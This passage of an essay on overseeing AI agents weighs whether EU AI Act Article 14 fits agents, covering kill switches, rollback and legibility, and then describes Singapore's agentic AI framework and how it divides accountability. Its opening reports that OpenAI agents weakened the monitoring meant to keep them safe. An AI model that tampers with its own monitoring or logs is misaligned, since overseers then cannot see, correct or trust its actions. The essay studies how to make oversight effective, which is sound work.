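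The agent must also be unable to tamper with the log. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe.

An overseer often needs to know only what the agent did. A payment to the wrong account, for example, needs to be reversed whatever the reason for it. But a rejected job applicant cannot work out what to dispute from a log of the agent's clicks, so the log is a poor substitute for an explanation.

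### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It covers an agent that shortlists job applicants, for example, but not one that orders office chairs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the abilities Article 14 lists for overseers depend on two assumptions that often fail for agents. These are that a person can make sense of the system's behaviour in real time, and that someone can halt the system or reverse what it has done.

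Agents can work faster than people can follow, and several agents may pass work to one another. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult when an agent keeps encountering new situations. A rollback needs an earlier safe state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent money or published a document. Gardhouse and colleagues add that constant supervision would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

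They also find gaps in who has to do what. A company that builds an agent often uses another company's model and may not get enough information about it to help overseers interpret the agent's behaviour. Deployers have to appoint competent overseers, but in their reading the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement complex oversight measures, even those the provider has specified.

The opposing view is that the duty is flexible enough to fit agents. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves describe Article 14 as "relatively non-prescriptive". Providers have to enable the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person need not follow every step. A provider could combine spending limits, approval for irreversible actions, alerts and later log reviews. Gaube and colleagues lend this reading some support, since their systemic layer of oversight does not depend on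 correcting individual outputs in real time.

The flexible reading seems better for most agents, but while proportionality can change the means of oversight, it can hardly excuse a provider from making oversight effective. If a hiring agent can send 500 rejections before anyone can react, arguing that real-time control is disproportionate doesn't protect the applicants. The provider should instead prevent the agent from sending rejections, or delay them for a day so that a recruiter can review the list. On this reading, Article 14 limits the authority a high-risk agent may have, and the objection that nobody can reverse an agent's actions is a reason to let it take fewer irreversible actions.

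Gardhouse and colleagues' argument about legibility is better supported. A delay helps only if the recruiter uses it to check the list and can tell what is wrong with it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the hidden defects, though they tended to catch more when they took longer. Flexible wording lets providers decide how much checking is enough, at least until there are standards or court decisions on agents.

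### Singapore's two kinds of responsibility

Singapore's framework gives organisations guidance specifically for AI agents. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). A revised version followed in May. The framework has four parts: advance limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls, and end-user responsibility.

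Separating the second part from the fourth is useful because people easily confuse being accountable for an agent with using it. Under human accountability, IMDA wants the organisation to divide responsibility among its leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, and to set out its suppliers' obligations in contracts, but the organisation remains accountable for what its agents do. This part also covers approval points for risky actions and checks on whether the approvals work. IMDA suggests recording how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since very quick responses may be a sign of fatigue. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

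To use agents responsibly, customers and other outsiders who deal with a company's agent should know that it is an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who use agents at work should also get training in how agents fail. IMDA wants them to keep practising the basic skills of their jobs so they can keep working if the agent breaks down.

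The accounting and consulting firm PwC illustrates the division of responsibility in a case study about agents that draft reports. One person, the use case owner, is responsible for whether the tool is appropriate and properly overseen. A technical team maintains it and monitors changes to the model. The employees who use it must check each draft before relying on it. If a wrong figure reaches a final report, the employee should have caught it, but the firm must also look at the use case owner, who was responsible for making sure that employees were able to check.

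The accountability part is mostly about human oversight. The end-user part mixes transparency with human agency, for example when it suggests letting users set their own approval thresholds. But it also suggests telling users to double-check all of an agent's output. A company could use such a notice to blame customers for its agent's mistakes, even though they know the least about how the agent works. IMDA's position that organisations stay accountable is a good answer in principle, but the framework is guidance and does not itself give customers a right to compensation.

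People who never use the agent get less attention. In a case study on X0PA's recruitment software, the agents give human recruiters scores and reasons for the ranking, and the recruiters approve the shortlist and the final selection. The case study doesn't describe any explanation for applicants. A rejected applicant is neither accountable for the agent nor one of its end users, so a company could follow both parts and still give that person no reasons for the rejection.
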